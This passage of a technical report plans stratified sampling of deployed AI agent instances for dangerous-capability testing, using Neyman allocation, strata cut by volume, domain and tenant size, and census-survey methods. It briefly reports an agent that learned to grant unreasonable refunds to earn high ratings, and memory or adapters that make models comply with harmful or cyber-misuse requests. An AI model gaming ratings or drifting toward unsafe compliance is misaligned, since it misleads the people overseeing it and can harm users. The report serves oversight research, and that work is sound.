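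They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. It then began treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was a small test, but it matters for sampling because this mechanism would produce a different relation between volume and drift.

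If each interaction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of teaching an instance a damaging lesson, the share of instances that have learned one after m interactions is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᵐ, which is 1% after 100 interactions and 63% after 10,000. If drift works like this, heavily and lightly used instances differ greatly, so grouping by volume helps a lot. If it works as it did in most of the runs by Zhao and colleagues, most of the change happens within the first tasks, and an instance with 200 tasks differs little from one with 2,000.

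### Capability after stored experience

Both groups measured safety behaviour, mainly whether an agent refuses. A fleet test for dangerous capability measures whether an instance can do the task, and an agent can stop refusing without gaining any skill. But part of the rise in attack success in the household experiments was a gain in ability. Between 18% and 39% of the switches from safe to unsafe behaviour, depending on the model, happened mainly because stored experience fixed the format of the agent's output, so that it could finish a task that had previously failed.

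Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure ability directly, on harmless benchmarks:

- In *Mem²Evolve* (2026), an agent that starts with memory from part of a benchmark does better on the rest, and most of the gain comes from a small initial memory. The agent also writes its own tools. Without that ability its average success fell by 10 percentage points, against 3 to 5 points when the researchers removed one of its two kinds of stored experience.
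- *Darwinian Memory* (2026) reports that the success of agents that operate a graphical screen rose over five rounds of accumulated experience, by 24.0% for one model and 29.4% for another, with small dips along the way.
- In *Evo-Memory* (2025), the results depended on the order of the tasks. The strongest agent did best when the hard tasks came first.

These results suggest that ability rises with use, with diminishing gains, but two other experiments show that it can also fall. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a sequence of 450 software tasks with several kinds of memory, and regularly tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks it had never seen. With two existing memory designs, the same two that Zhao and colleagues used, success rose at first and then dropped below that of the same model without memory, although the memory stores kept growing. The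 researchers suggest that new entries crowded out useful old ones and that the agents kept retrieving lessons from flawed attempts.

Their own design, Hippo, compares several attempts at the same task and replaces outdated entries instead of only adding new ones. After 400 tasks, the agent with Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, 24 and 22 points more than the best of the other memory designs. Each test had only 50 tasks, so its standard error is five to seven points, but the gaps are much larger than that. Whether a busy instance is more or less capable than a new one may therefore depend on the provider's memory software.

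In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents built on six models do a task with a calendar, to-do list or mail service, then a similar task after the service had changed one detail without notice, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain the detail, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience. Failures increased with the number of earlier tasks. After a tool update, the busiest instances could therefore temporarily become the least capable. The capability test could also understate what an instance can do for its own user if the test's tools differ from the ones the instance has learned to use.

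None of these experiments tested a dangerous capability, and all of them counted tasks in a laboratory, not messages from real users. They justify trying volume as a stratifier, but not assuming that the exceedance rate rises with it.

### How unevenly people use AI systems

Use is very uneven, at least between companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers each month by output tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes) per active user. In June 2026, the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms, which OpenAI defines as the middle tenth, up from 2.6 times in January. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the gap appears in all industries and company sizes.

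The same firms make more use of the features that let instances diverge. In the top tenth, 19% of weekly users use skills, compared with 3% in typical firms. For plugins, which bundle skills with connections to company data and tools, the shares are 21% and 9%. Volume and stored skills are therefore related at the level of the firm, but only loosely, since 81% of weekly users in the top tenth don't use skills.

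These figures compare firms, while a fleet sample consists of instances. A firm's average leaves out the differences between its users, so if each user has an instance, volume must vary more across instances than across firm averages. Firms are also ranked again each month, so the top tenth in June may not be the same firms as in January. If the gap has tripled in five months, stratum boundaries that fit the fleet in January would probably no longer fit it in June.

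### What to count

A provider could measure volume in messages, tokens, stored memory entries or time since first use, and these measures can rank instances in opposite orders. For example, a hypothetical cooking assistant might have received 4,000 short messages from its owner in a year and answered each with about 200 tokens, while a month-old coding agent might have completed 60 long jobs of 50,000 tokens each. The cooking assistant has 67 times as many messages and is 12 times as old, but the coding agent has produced 3 million tokens to the assistant's 800,000 and has far more experience of the kind the experiments studied.

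Messages are the easiest to count, but they are a poor measure of what agents do, because one instruction can start hours of work. Token counts measure that work better. OpenAI describes them as an imperfect measure of business value but a useful proxy for depth of use. Token counts also depend on the product. In June 2026, Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, generated 64% of the output tokens that business customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. A new model that writes longer answers would raise every instance's count without adding any experience.

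The number of stored entries depends heavily on the memory software, although it seems the most direct measure because the model retrieves those entries. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the same 400 tasks left 83 entries with Hippo and 270 and 665 with the other two designs, and the agent with the fewest entries performed best. Entry counts can therefore rank instances only within one memory design. Where agents write their own tools, the number of tools might be a better guide, given how much tools contributed in *Mem²Evolve*.

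Time since first use is the weakest of the four measures on its own, because an old account may have been idle for most of that time. None of these experiments varied it. It does show whether an instance's memory predates the latest change to its tools, which matters if the failures Xu and colleagues found also occur in real products.

The experiments all measured experience in completed tasks, so a count of tasks would be easier to compare with them than any of these four. Whatever the unit, the provider should count everything since the instance's memory began, not just the last month, because stored experience accumulates. If the user erases the memory, the count should start again from zero. (All of this assumes that the records are accurate, which they may not be.)

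### The cumulative square-root rule

After choosing a measure, the evaluator must decide where to divide the strata. The statistician Tore Dalenius derived equations for the best boundaries, but they are hard to solve (Horgan, 2006, *Stratification of Skewed Populations*). In 1959, Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published a shortcut, the cumulative square-root rule, which surveys still use.

The next table applies the method to an invented fleet of 100,000 instances, different from the one in the earlier examples. The evaluator divides the range of volume into bins of equal width, takes the square root of the number of instances in each bin, and keeps a running total of the roots.

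| Tasks completed | Instances | Square root | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 57,600 | 240 | 240 |
| 100–199 | 19,600 | 140 | 380 |
| 200–299 | 10,000 | 100 | 480 |
| 300–399 | 6,400 | 80 | 560 |
| 400–499 | 2,500 | 50 | 610 |
| 500–599 | 1,600 | 40 | 650 |
| 600–699 | 900 | 30 | 680 |
| 700–799 | 900 | 30 | 710 |
| 800–899 | 400 | 20 | 730 |
| 900–999 | 100 | 10 | 740 |

To form four strata, the evaluator divides the final total by four, which gives 185, and finds the bins whose running totals are closest to 185, 370 and 555. Those totals are 240, 380 and 560, so the cuts fall at 100, 200 and 400 tasks. The strata contain 57,600, 19,600, 16,400 and 6,400 instances.

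The square root comes from the variance formula. Under Neyman allocation, the variance is (Σ WₕSₕ)²/n, so the best cuts make Σ WₕSₕ as small as possible. If a stratum is d tasks wide and contains about f instances at each task count, its share of the fleet, Wₕ, is proportional to f × d, and the standard deviation of volume inside it, Sₕ, is proportional to d. WₕSₕ is then proportional to f × d², which is the square of √f × d. The sum of √f × d over all strata is almost the same wherever the cuts fall, and numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. Each stratum should therefore receive an equal share of the cumulative √f.

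In this derivation, Sₕ is the standard deviation of volume, so the cuts are best for estimating the fleet's average volume, which the provider already knows from its records. They are also good for estimating exceedance if exceedance rises roughly in proportion to volume. *The construction of stratified designs in R with the package stratification* (Baillargeon and Rivest, 2011) describes software that implements the rule. Baillargeon and Rivest warn that using the same variable to form strata and to judge their precision can make a design look better than it is. According to the software's manual page, *strata.rule*, the user can specify how the outcome depends on the stratifier, but this affects only the sample size, not the cuts.

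The choice of bins is also partly arbitrary. Pfaffenberger and Rhyne, in *Construction of Strata Boundaries in Tax Auditing*, point out that little guidance exists on how wide to make them. Equal-width bins work badly with very skewed data. When Baillargeon and Rivest sorted 284 Swedish municipalities into 50 bins by real estate value, most bins were empty, and the top stratum covered 43 bins but contained only 15 municipalities.

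### Take-all strata for the largest units

Surveys of businesses usually deal with such extremes by testing the largest units in full. Lavallée and Hidiroglou's method, from *On the stratification of skewed populations* (1988), finds the cuts for a design with one take-all stratum and several sampled ones. The user sets the required precision, and the method looks for the cuts that achieve it with the smallest sample. With Neyman allocation, the sample size for any given set of cuts is

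n = N_T + (Σ NₕSₕ)² / (N²V + Σ NₕSₕ²)

where N_T is the number of units in the take-all stratum, V is the variance that the user will accept, and the sums run over the sampled strata. (The 1988 method used a different allocation, based on a power of each stratum's total.) Lowering the top cut moves more units into the take-all stratum, so N_T rises, but the remaining units vary less and need fewer tests. The algorithm starts from a rough set of cuts and adjusts them repeatedly to bring n down. It sometimes fails to settle on an answer, and *An implementation strategy for efficient convergence* sets out a way of running it that fails less often and in many cases gives smaller samples.

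A take-all stratum reduced the sample size needed for the Swedish survey. Baillargeon and Rivest wanted a standard error of 5% of the average real-estate value. The cumulative square-root design needed 41 municipalities to reach it, or 24 with the same cuts and a take-all top stratum. When they set aside only the three largest municipalities before making the cuts, the design needed 19.

For a yes-or-no outcome, however, a take-all stratum is rarely worth the extra tests. To reach a standard error of 0.1 percentage points in the fleet from the earlier sections, the provider would need 4,308 tests with all 1,000 extreme instances in a take-all stratum, but 3,765 with Neyman allocation across all four strata. Leaving the largest municipality out of a real estate sample can ruin the estimate because it can hold a sizeable part of the country's total, whereas an extreme instance counts as one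 instance out of 100,000, like any other.

This changes if the provider wants the exceedance rate per interaction, since each instance then counts in proportion to its traffic. In the earlier example, where one adapter handled half of all messages, a sample without that adapter would be nearly useless. The few busiest instances therefore belong in a take-all stratum, and the business-survey methods fit well.

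### Cuts at low volume

Now suppose exceedance in the invented fleet from the square-root table rises early and then levels off, as attack success did in the laboratory. For simplicity, assume the whole rise happens at 20 tasks. Of the 40,000 instances with fewer than 20 tasks, 0.1% exceed the threshold, and of the other 60,000, 5% do. The fleet's exceedance rate is 3.04%.

The table compares several sets of cuts, each with 1,000 tests and Neyman allocation based on the true rates.

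| Method | Cuts (tasks) | Variance | Simple random tests needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strata | none | 29.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| Square-root rule, bins of 100 | 100, 200, 400 | 27.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,090 |
| Square-root rule, bins of 20 | 80, 200, 400 | 26.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,100 |
| Geometric rule | 6, 32, 178 | 23.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,260 |
| One cut at the rise | 20 | 20.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,430 |

A single well-placed cut reduces the variance by 30%, while the three cuts from the square-root rule reduce it by 8%. The cuts at 200 and 400 tasks do not reduce the variance, because the instances on either side exceed at the same rate. The cut at 100 reduces it a little, but its lower stratum mixes 40,000 instances that almost never exceed with 17,600 that exceed at a rate of 5%.

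Narrower bins hardly change this. For the third row, the first bin of 57,600 instances is split into five bins, each 20 tasks wide, holding 40,000, 7,000, 4,500, 3,500 and 2,600 instances, and each of the other bins is split evenly. The first cut moves only from 100 tasks to 80, because the rule places cuts to even out the spread of volume, and most of that spread lies well above 20 tasks. The Lavallée–Hidiroglou method has the same weakness if the evaluator treats volume as the outcome, since it was designed around the largest units.

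The geometric rule, which Gunning and Horgan proposed in 2004, does better here. It makes each cut a fixed multiple of the one before. With a smallest value of 1 task, a largest of 1,000 and four strata, the multiple is the fourth root of 1,000, or about 5.6, which gives cuts at about 6, 32 and 178 tasks. The cut at 32 is close to the rise only by luck, because the cuts depend entirely on the smallest and largest values in the fleet. If the busiest instance had completed 100,000 tasks, the cuts would be at about 18, 316 and 5,600. The rule also fails if any instance has a volume of zero, because every cut would then be zero. Unused instances therefore need their own stratum.

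*A generalization of the Lavallée and Hidiroglou algorithm for stratification* (Rivest, 2002) accounts for differences between the outcome and the stratifier by modeling them when it searches for cuts. One of its two models is a regression on a logarithmic scale, and the other assumes that the outcome equals the stratifier for most units and differs greatly for a few. Neither fits a yes-or-no outcome whose probability rises early and then stays flat.

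The evaluator can still apply the idea by guessing the exceedance rate in each narrow bin of volume, calculating Σ WₕSₕ for every possible set of cuts, and choosing the set with the smallest sum. With 50 bins and four strata there are 18,424 sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. The result depends on the guess, so it makes sense to repeat the search with a rate that rises early, one that rises steadily, and one that rises and then falls, as Song and colleagues observed.

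An evaluator who doesn't know where the rise happens can also make several low cuts, such as at 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks. In this fleet, they would give the same variance as the single cut at 20. Splitting a stratum never increases Σ WₕSₕ, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is a concave function of its rate, so the average standard deviation of two parts is at most that of the whole. However, the evaluator has to estimate a separate Sₕ for each extra stratum. One or two cuts at high volume are still worth keeping, in case ability falls in the busiest instances or damaging lessons accumulate over thousands of interactions.

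## Grouping instances by subject domain and tenant size

Interaction volume measures how much work an instance has done, but not what kind. An assistant that has completed 3,000 marketing tasks and one that has completed 3,000 network-security tasks fall into the same volume stratum, though the security assistant is much more likely to have stored procedures that help break into a network. Grouping by subject domain separates them. Tenant size is probably a weaker predictor of whether an instance exceeds the threshold, but it affects how many people can use one that does.

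### The right domains depend on the test

An instance adapted to chemistry may exceed a chemistry threshold because its memory holds working procedures, its adapter learned from technical data, or its stored context makes it less likely to refuse the test questions. None of this would help it much on a test of network intrusion. Dividing instances by domain is therefore useful when the domains are close to the skill under test, and a division that works well for one test can be harmful for another.

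In another invented fleet of 100,000 instances, 2,000 work mainly on security, 18,000 on programming, 1,000 on chemistry and 79,000 on everything else. On the intrusion test, 15% of security instances, 3% of programming instances and 0.2% of the rest exceed the threshold. On the chemistry test, 20% of chemistry instances and 0.2% of the rest exceed it. The evaluator scores the same 1,000 instances on both tests. For each design, the table gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

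| Design | Intrusion test | Chemistry test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strata and Neyman allocation for intrusion (security, programming, other) | 1,830 | 660 |
| Strata and Neyman allocation for chemistry (chemistry, other) | 930 | 1,700 |
| All four strata, average of the two allocations | 1,600 | 1,500 |

For chemistry, the intrusion design is worse than using no strata. It gives the 80,000 "other" instances only 486 tests, of which about six go to chemistry instances, each with a weight of 165. The compromise in the last row keeps most of the benefit for both tests, but the evaluator has to decide on both before drawing the sample, because six chemistry instances are too few to form a stratum afterward.

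### Evidence from models adapted to a domain

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, to medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 training examples for each. After each step they calculated a safety score out of 100, which averages how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is and how free it is of social bias. With ordinary adapter training, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after programming. After two more domains, finance and science, it was 24.9.

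Training on the first three domains in each of the six possible orders gave final scores between 40.5 and 44.9. Because every order covers the same three domains, the final scores can't show whether one domain did more harm than the others. The training method made a large difference. With the paper's own method, which steers training away from the parts of the adapter that affect safety, the score after three domains was 85.2, so two tenants in the same domain could have very different instances if they were trained with different methods.

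The same experiment also gives some evidence on ability. The model's combined score on medical, legal and programming tests rose from 38.2 to 62.7, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 46.1 to 44.8. Mistral-7B, another small model, showed the same pattern. The adapters improved the models in the subjects they were trained on and little else, which would make domain a good stratifier for capability. But these are harmless professional skills, and a 2023 model of this size had a lot of room to improve on them. A current frontier model would probably gain much less from 5,000 examples.

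Models that strangers have adapted and published are closer to a real fleet. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compares such models from Hugging Face with the official instruction-following versions they came from. The table gives the changes for six of them, in points out of 100, with purposes inferred mainly from the models' names. A negative number in the third column means the model complied with more requests for help with cyberattacks than its official version did.

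| Model | Apparent purpose | Resistance to cyber misuse | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-instruct | programming | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| Sushi-Coder | programming | −15.8 | −16.9 |
| APIGen-FC | calling software tools | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | calling software tools | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | calling software tools | +8.2 | −0.6 |
| CyberXP Agent | security | +16.2 | −9.9 |

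Models with the same purpose changed by very different amounts, or in opposite directions, and the model that appeared to be for security became more resistant to misuse. Han and Takahashi conclude that neither the task on a model's description page nor its safety notes can replace testing. For a fleet, this is a reason not to rely on the domain that a tenant declares.

The audit is much weaker evidence on capability. The cyber score records only whether a model complied with a request, not whether its answer would work. The general score does measure ability and fell in all 12 of the smallest adapted models, but the official version of the Llama model scored only 16.9 out of 100 on it, so there was little ability to lose. The researchers also chose well-documented models rather than a random sample, and the three automated judges agreed unanimously on only 22% of the answers. The audit therefore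 gives no estimate of how common a change is and does not settle whether adaptation to security work makes a model better at attacks.

An experiment with stored memories supports the idea that subject matter counts, though it again concerns safety. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces PS-Bench, a benchmark that gives harmful requests to assistants that remember months of harmless conversation with a simulated user. The researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries or illness, and repeated the same requests. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or became rarer in the others. The researchers suggest that a matching memory gives the model an innocent explanation for the request.

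If the same happens in a capability test, a chemistry instance could score higher on dangerous chemistry questions only because it refuses fewer of them. Its user would also benefit from fewer refusals, so the higher score would not be an error, but it would not show that the instance had learned any chemistry.

### Which domain does an instance belong to?

A tenant's industry is easy to look up, but it is a poor substitute for the subject of an instance's work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, used software to sort 8.7 million messages from 973 business customers into 60 kinds of task. The share of users who did a given task at least once in a week differed noticeably by industry. Financial and tax tasks, for example, were much more common in finance and insurance. Industries looked more alike when the researchers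 counted messages instead of users, because writing documents, technical computer work and drafting messages made up much of the traffic in every industry.

Departments are not much better as a guide to an instance's subject domain. According to OpenAI, programming accounts for almost 60% of the messages that design staff send to agents, and about a third of the messages in recruiting departments concern operating computer systems and other agents. An instance in a design team may therefore have considerable programming experience. Usage also changes quickly. Between February and June 2026, the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold among engineers.

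The labels should therefore come from each instance's own work, and the evaluator has to choose between labelling by the most common topic and labelling by any contact with the tested domain. Labelling by the most common topic would put a large part of the fleet under "writing", including a chemist's assistant that mostly drafts emails but also keeps a dozen synthesis procedures. For a dangerous skill, it seems better to start from the test: an instance counts as a chemistry instance if it has, say, completed 20 chemistry tasks or stored any chemistry skill. The cutoff is a guess, and a cutoff that is too low fills the stratum with instances that have hardly touched the subject. (Software that assigns topics also makes mistakes, which have consequences of their own.)

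### Large tenants

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees used AI in some business function, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The rate also varied by sector, at 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Chatterji and colleagues found the same tendency for larger firms when they studied adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise among US public companies. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt it in a given year than the others, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. The typical adopter had 2,934 employees, and the typical non-adopter had 424.

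These figures help predict which tenants the sampling frame will contain, but not whether an instance at a large tenant is more likely to exceed a threshold.

Chatterji and colleagues found that larger adopting companies had fewer active users per employee than smaller ones, but about as many messages per active user. A company with ten times the workforce had only about 0.5% fewer messages per active user, well within the margin of error. If an instance changes mainly through use, this is some indirect evidence that a personal assistant at a company of 50,000 people has changed about as much as one at a company of 500. They caution that their figures cover only US public companies and may not hold for startups or small private firms.

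Large tenants are more likely to have an adapter, however. Microsoft's tuning service is open only to tenants with thousands of licences, and companies that adopt ChatGPT Enterprise also tend to spend heavily on research, so some will have technical data worth training on. But the useful variable is then the adapter, which a provider that hosts adapters can record directly instead of inferring from headcount.

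Grouping by the tenant's industry has a similar weakness. In June 2026, OpenAI found that the top tenth of firms in information and technology generated 11.7 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in the same industry, while in manufacturing the ratio was 5.3. Use at typical firms was similar across industries, so an industry label would mostly separate tenants that resemble one another. It would help with the heaviest users, but usage volume already identifies them.

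Tenant size matters much more if the evaluator wants to estimate the share of users with access to an instance above the threshold. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 shared instances, and 2% exceed the threshold at every tenant size.

| Tenant size | Instances | Users per instance | Share of users | Proportional tests | Tests for the per-user rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8,000 | 10 | 7% | 400 | 51 |
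| Medium | 1,500 | 100 | 13% | 75 | 95 |
| Large | 400 | 1,000 | 35% | 20 | 254 |
| Very large | 100 | 5,000 | 44% | 5 | 100 |

Proportional allocation is the best choice for estimating the per-instance rate because Sₕ is the same in every stratum. With 500 tests, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. For the per-user rate, the same tests give a standard error of 2.9 points, which is too large to be useful when the true rate is 2%. The error is this large because only five of the tests go to the very large tenants, which have 44% of the users.

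To estimate the per-user rate, the evaluator replaces the number of instances in Neyman's formula with the number of users, which gives the last column. The formula assigns 221 tests to the very large tenants, which have only 100 instances, so they become a take-all stratum. This reduces the standard error of the per-user rate from 2.9 points to 0.3. But it raises the standard error of the per-instance rate from 0.6 points to 1.6, since the 8,000 small tenants now get only 51 tests. An evaluator who wants both rates has to pay for more tests or accept a compromise. (Separate figures for each size class are a different aim again, and need their own allocation.)

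### Crossing three stratifiers

Crossing four volume classes, ten domains and four tenant sizes gives 160 cells. A budget of 1,000 tests allows about six per cell, which is too few to learn much about any of them. If a cell's exceedance rate is 1%, six tests will find no exceedance 94% of the time, in which case the evaluator will probably conclude that the cell does not vary.

The cells are also very uneven. The example fleet from the earlier sections has 1,000 instances in its extreme volume class, an average of 25 for each of the 40 combinations of domain and size. Neyman allocation gives this class 72 tests, which is fewer than two per cell. A minimum of two tests per cell would alone use 320 of the 1,000 tests in total.

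Some stratifiers are not worth that trouble, and a short calculation can show which. When exceedance rates are low, Sₕ is close to √pₕ. Suppose the evaluator splits every stratum in the same way, into parts with shares aₖ of its instances and exceedance rates in the proportions rₖ. The variance under Neyman allocation then falls to

(Σ aₖ√rₖ)² / Σ aₖrₖ

of its previous value. Only the ratios between the rates matter, so the evaluator can try out guesses without knowing the rates themselves.

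| Share of instances in the higher-rate group | Its rate relative to the others | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3% |
| 20% | 3 times | 6% |
| 5% | 10 times | 15% |
| 1% | 100 times | 40% |

A stratifier is most valuable when it isolates a small group with a very high rate. A chemistry stratum may do that on a chemistry test, but tenant size almost certainly doesn't, at least for the per-instance rate. Even if instances at the largest tenants exceeded the threshold one and a half times as often as other instances, stratifying by size would save the equivalent of about four tests in 1,000 and quadruple the number of cells.

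These gains also depend on the new stratifier being unrelated to the existing ones. Many of the busiest instances are probably programming agents, so once the evaluator has stratified the fleet by volume, adding a programming stratum may help less than the table shows.

### Merging cells and sorting the frame

For the intrusion test, the evaluator can cut the 160 cells down in three steps:

- Merge the eight domains that have little to do with intrusion into one, which leaves security, programming and everything else. That makes 48 cells, with about 21 tests each.
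- Drop tenant size as a stratifier and use it to sort the frame instead. That makes 12 cells, with about 83 tests each.
- Merge any cell that is still too small with the neighbouring volume class in the same domain. If 2% of extreme instances work on security, that cell has only 20 members, and it can join the 140 heavy security instances.

The last merger barely reduces precision. If 60% of the extreme security instances and 30% of the heavy ones exceed, merging the two cells raises the standard error for the whole fleet by about 0.03%. Merging the security instances with the marketing ones would raise it far more, because that would combine a small group with a high rate and a large group with a low one.

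The US Census Bureau uses the same methods on a much larger scale in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers companies' performance, staffing, demand and use of AI. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the strata are combinations of industry sector and state. Four small sectors, including mining and utilities, each form a single national stratum, because dividing them by state would leave too few businesses in each stratum. Within every stratum, the Bureau sorts the list by metropolitan area and annual payroll before it draws the sample. The survey has roughly 800 strata for about 1.2 million sampled businesses, or about 1,500 per stratum, compared with the provider's six tests per cell.

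Sorting gives an evaluator much of the benefit of extra strata without extra cells. Evaluators usually pick a random starting point in the sorted list and then take every kth entry. The heavy stratum in the example fleet has 7,000 instances and gets 239 tests, so the evaluator takes about every 29th. If 700 of the instances belong to large tenants and the list is sorted by tenant size, the sample always contains 23 or 24 of them. An ordinary random draw could easily contain as few as 15 or as many as 33. However, a sample with only one random starting point has no exact formula for its error. Evaluators usually apply the formula for a random sample, which overstates the error somewhat if the sorting has helped.

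The Census Bureau uses proportional allocation, not Neyman's. Its questionnaire has 24 questions, and no single set of standard deviations would suit them all. The Bureau also publishes results by sector, by state and for the 25 largest metropolitan areas (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025), so every part of the country needs a reasonable sample. A provider who tests each instance for a single capability has less reason to use proportional allocation.

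The survey is voluntary, and the Bureau makes up for missing answers by raising the weights of similar businesses that did respond. An evaluator can do the same when tenants refuse a test. If the evaluator samples 40 security instances with a weight of 50 each, and tenants allow tests on 32 of them, each of the 32 gets a weight of 50 × 40/32 = 62.5. This assumes that the untested instances resemble the others in their group, which is doubtful if tenants with sensitive work refuse more often.

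Ideally, the Bureau would adjust its weights for nonresponse separately for every combination of state, sector and size, but many of those groups would have fewer than ten respondents, which would make the weights erratic. It therefore adjusts twice, first by state and size, then by sector and size. It merges neighbouring size classes that have fewer than ten respondents, but never merges states or sectors. A provider could adjust first by volume and domain, then by volume and tenant size. The Bureau notes that its method misses nonresponse that depends on a particular combination of state and sector. The provider's version would likewise miss refusals that are common only among, say, large tenants in chemistry.

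The Bureau also sorts the sampled businesses and assigns them in turn to six groups, so that each group has about the same mix of industries and places. It then surveys the groups in turn, one every two weeks. A provider could split its 1,000 tests into six rounds in the same way to watch for changes during the year, though each round of about 167 tests would give much less precise results than all 1,000 together.

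### Would a fourth stratifier serve better?

The PS-Bench experiments raise the question of whether an instance's type of memory would predict harmful answers better than its tenant's size. Guo and colleagues gave five memory systems the harmless chat histories of ten simulated users, ran each system with five models, and measured how often the assistants answered harmful requests. Every system retrieved three memories at a time. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers without memory and with the memory systems that did best and worst on each model.

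| Model | No memory | Lowest with memory | Highest with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 (A-Mem) | 29.3 (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 (Mem0) | 29.7 (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 (Mem0) | 24.9 (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 (Mem0) | 22.2 (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 (Mem0) | 30.9 (LDAgent) |

Memory raised the rate in all 25 combinations. The researchers conclude that systems that keep detailed records of events do more damage than those that store abstract summaries, such as Mem0. That fits four of the five models, but on GPT-4o, A-Mem had the lowest rate even though it keeps detailed records, so the ranking depends partly on the model.

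For sampling, whether an instance has memory matters more than which memory system it uses. If exceedance rates in two halves of a fleet differed as much as the rates for the best and worst memory systems here, splitting the fleet by memory system would reduce the variance by at most 2%. If they differed as much as DeepSeek-V3.2's rates with no memory and with its worst memory system, splitting by whether instances have memory would reduce it by 12%. The memory results are rates of harmful answers, not shares of instances above a capability threshold, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

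For capability, memory design may matter more. In the software experiments by Song and colleagues, the best memory design scored 22 points higher than the next-best on unseen tasks. If the threshold fell between those two scores, memory design alone could determine which instances exceed it. Stratifying by memory design would help only a provider whose instances use different memory software. Most instances of one product probably share the same memory system, so it would be more practical to stratify by product and version, which a provider can record exactly.

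Within one product, the provider can group instances by what they have stored: nothing, text memories only, or skills and adapters. Separating those that have stored nothing is particularly useful because they differ from the released model only in their settings, so they should all fall on the same side of the threshold. Their Sₕ is then close to zero, and a few tests are enough to check that the records are right.

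Suppose half of the 70,000 light instances in the example fleet have stored nothing and never exceed the threshold, so all 70 exceedances in that stratum come from the other half. Separating the two halves reduces the variance for the whole fleet by 19%, far more than grouping by tenant size is likely to, and adds only one stratum.

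## Learning how much each group varies

Neyman allocation requires each group's standard deviation, which an evaluator can guess from earlier rounds, a cheaper test, or a pilot (a small first round of the same test). A bad guess makes the estimate less precise. Using the same results for both the guess and the estimate can also bias the estimate, and this bias can be large when exceedances are rare.

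### Guesses from earlier rounds

A provider that tests its fleet every few months can calculate each Sₕ from the exceedance rates of the previous round. Those rates will be somewhat out of date, because the instances keep learning, but the allocation depends only on the relative sizes of the Sₕ. If every rate in the example fleet doubled between rounds, the old allocation would still have a variance only 0.4% above the minimum. An uneven change has a larger effect. If a new memory feature raised only the light stratum's rate, from 0.1% to 1%, the variance would be 34% above the minimum.

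A single round gives little information about a stratum with a very low rate. A round of 346 tests on light instances has about a 70% chance of finding no exceedance. If the evaluator pools five such rounds, that chance falls to 18%, but the oldest results describe a fleet that has since changed.

### Guesses from a cheaper test

An evaluator can also guess the variances without running the expensive test at all. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, the researchers did this to estimate a large model's accuracy from a few labelled questions. They had a smaller model answer every question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning. Questions on which all ten answers agreed formed one stratum, and the rest formed four more. In each stratum, the average share of answers that matched the most common answer stood in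 for pₕ. The number of labels was then proportional to

Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75)

The main comparison of allocation rules used 3,000 academic questions, with a 2-billion-parameter model as the guide to a 9-billion-parameter one. All the rules used the same strata. The next table gives each rule's mean squared error as a percentage of a simple random sample's, averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

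| Allocation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of stratum size | 86.3% |
| Guessed from the smaller model | 83.7% |
| Ideal (true standard deviations) | 82.8% |

Allocating labels by the guesses achieved nearly all of the available gain. At a budget of 100 labels it did better than the ideal allocation (80.7% for the guesses, 85.7% for the ideal), which must be mostly due to chance in the simulation. On four benchmarks, with different pairs of models, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling for the same precision.

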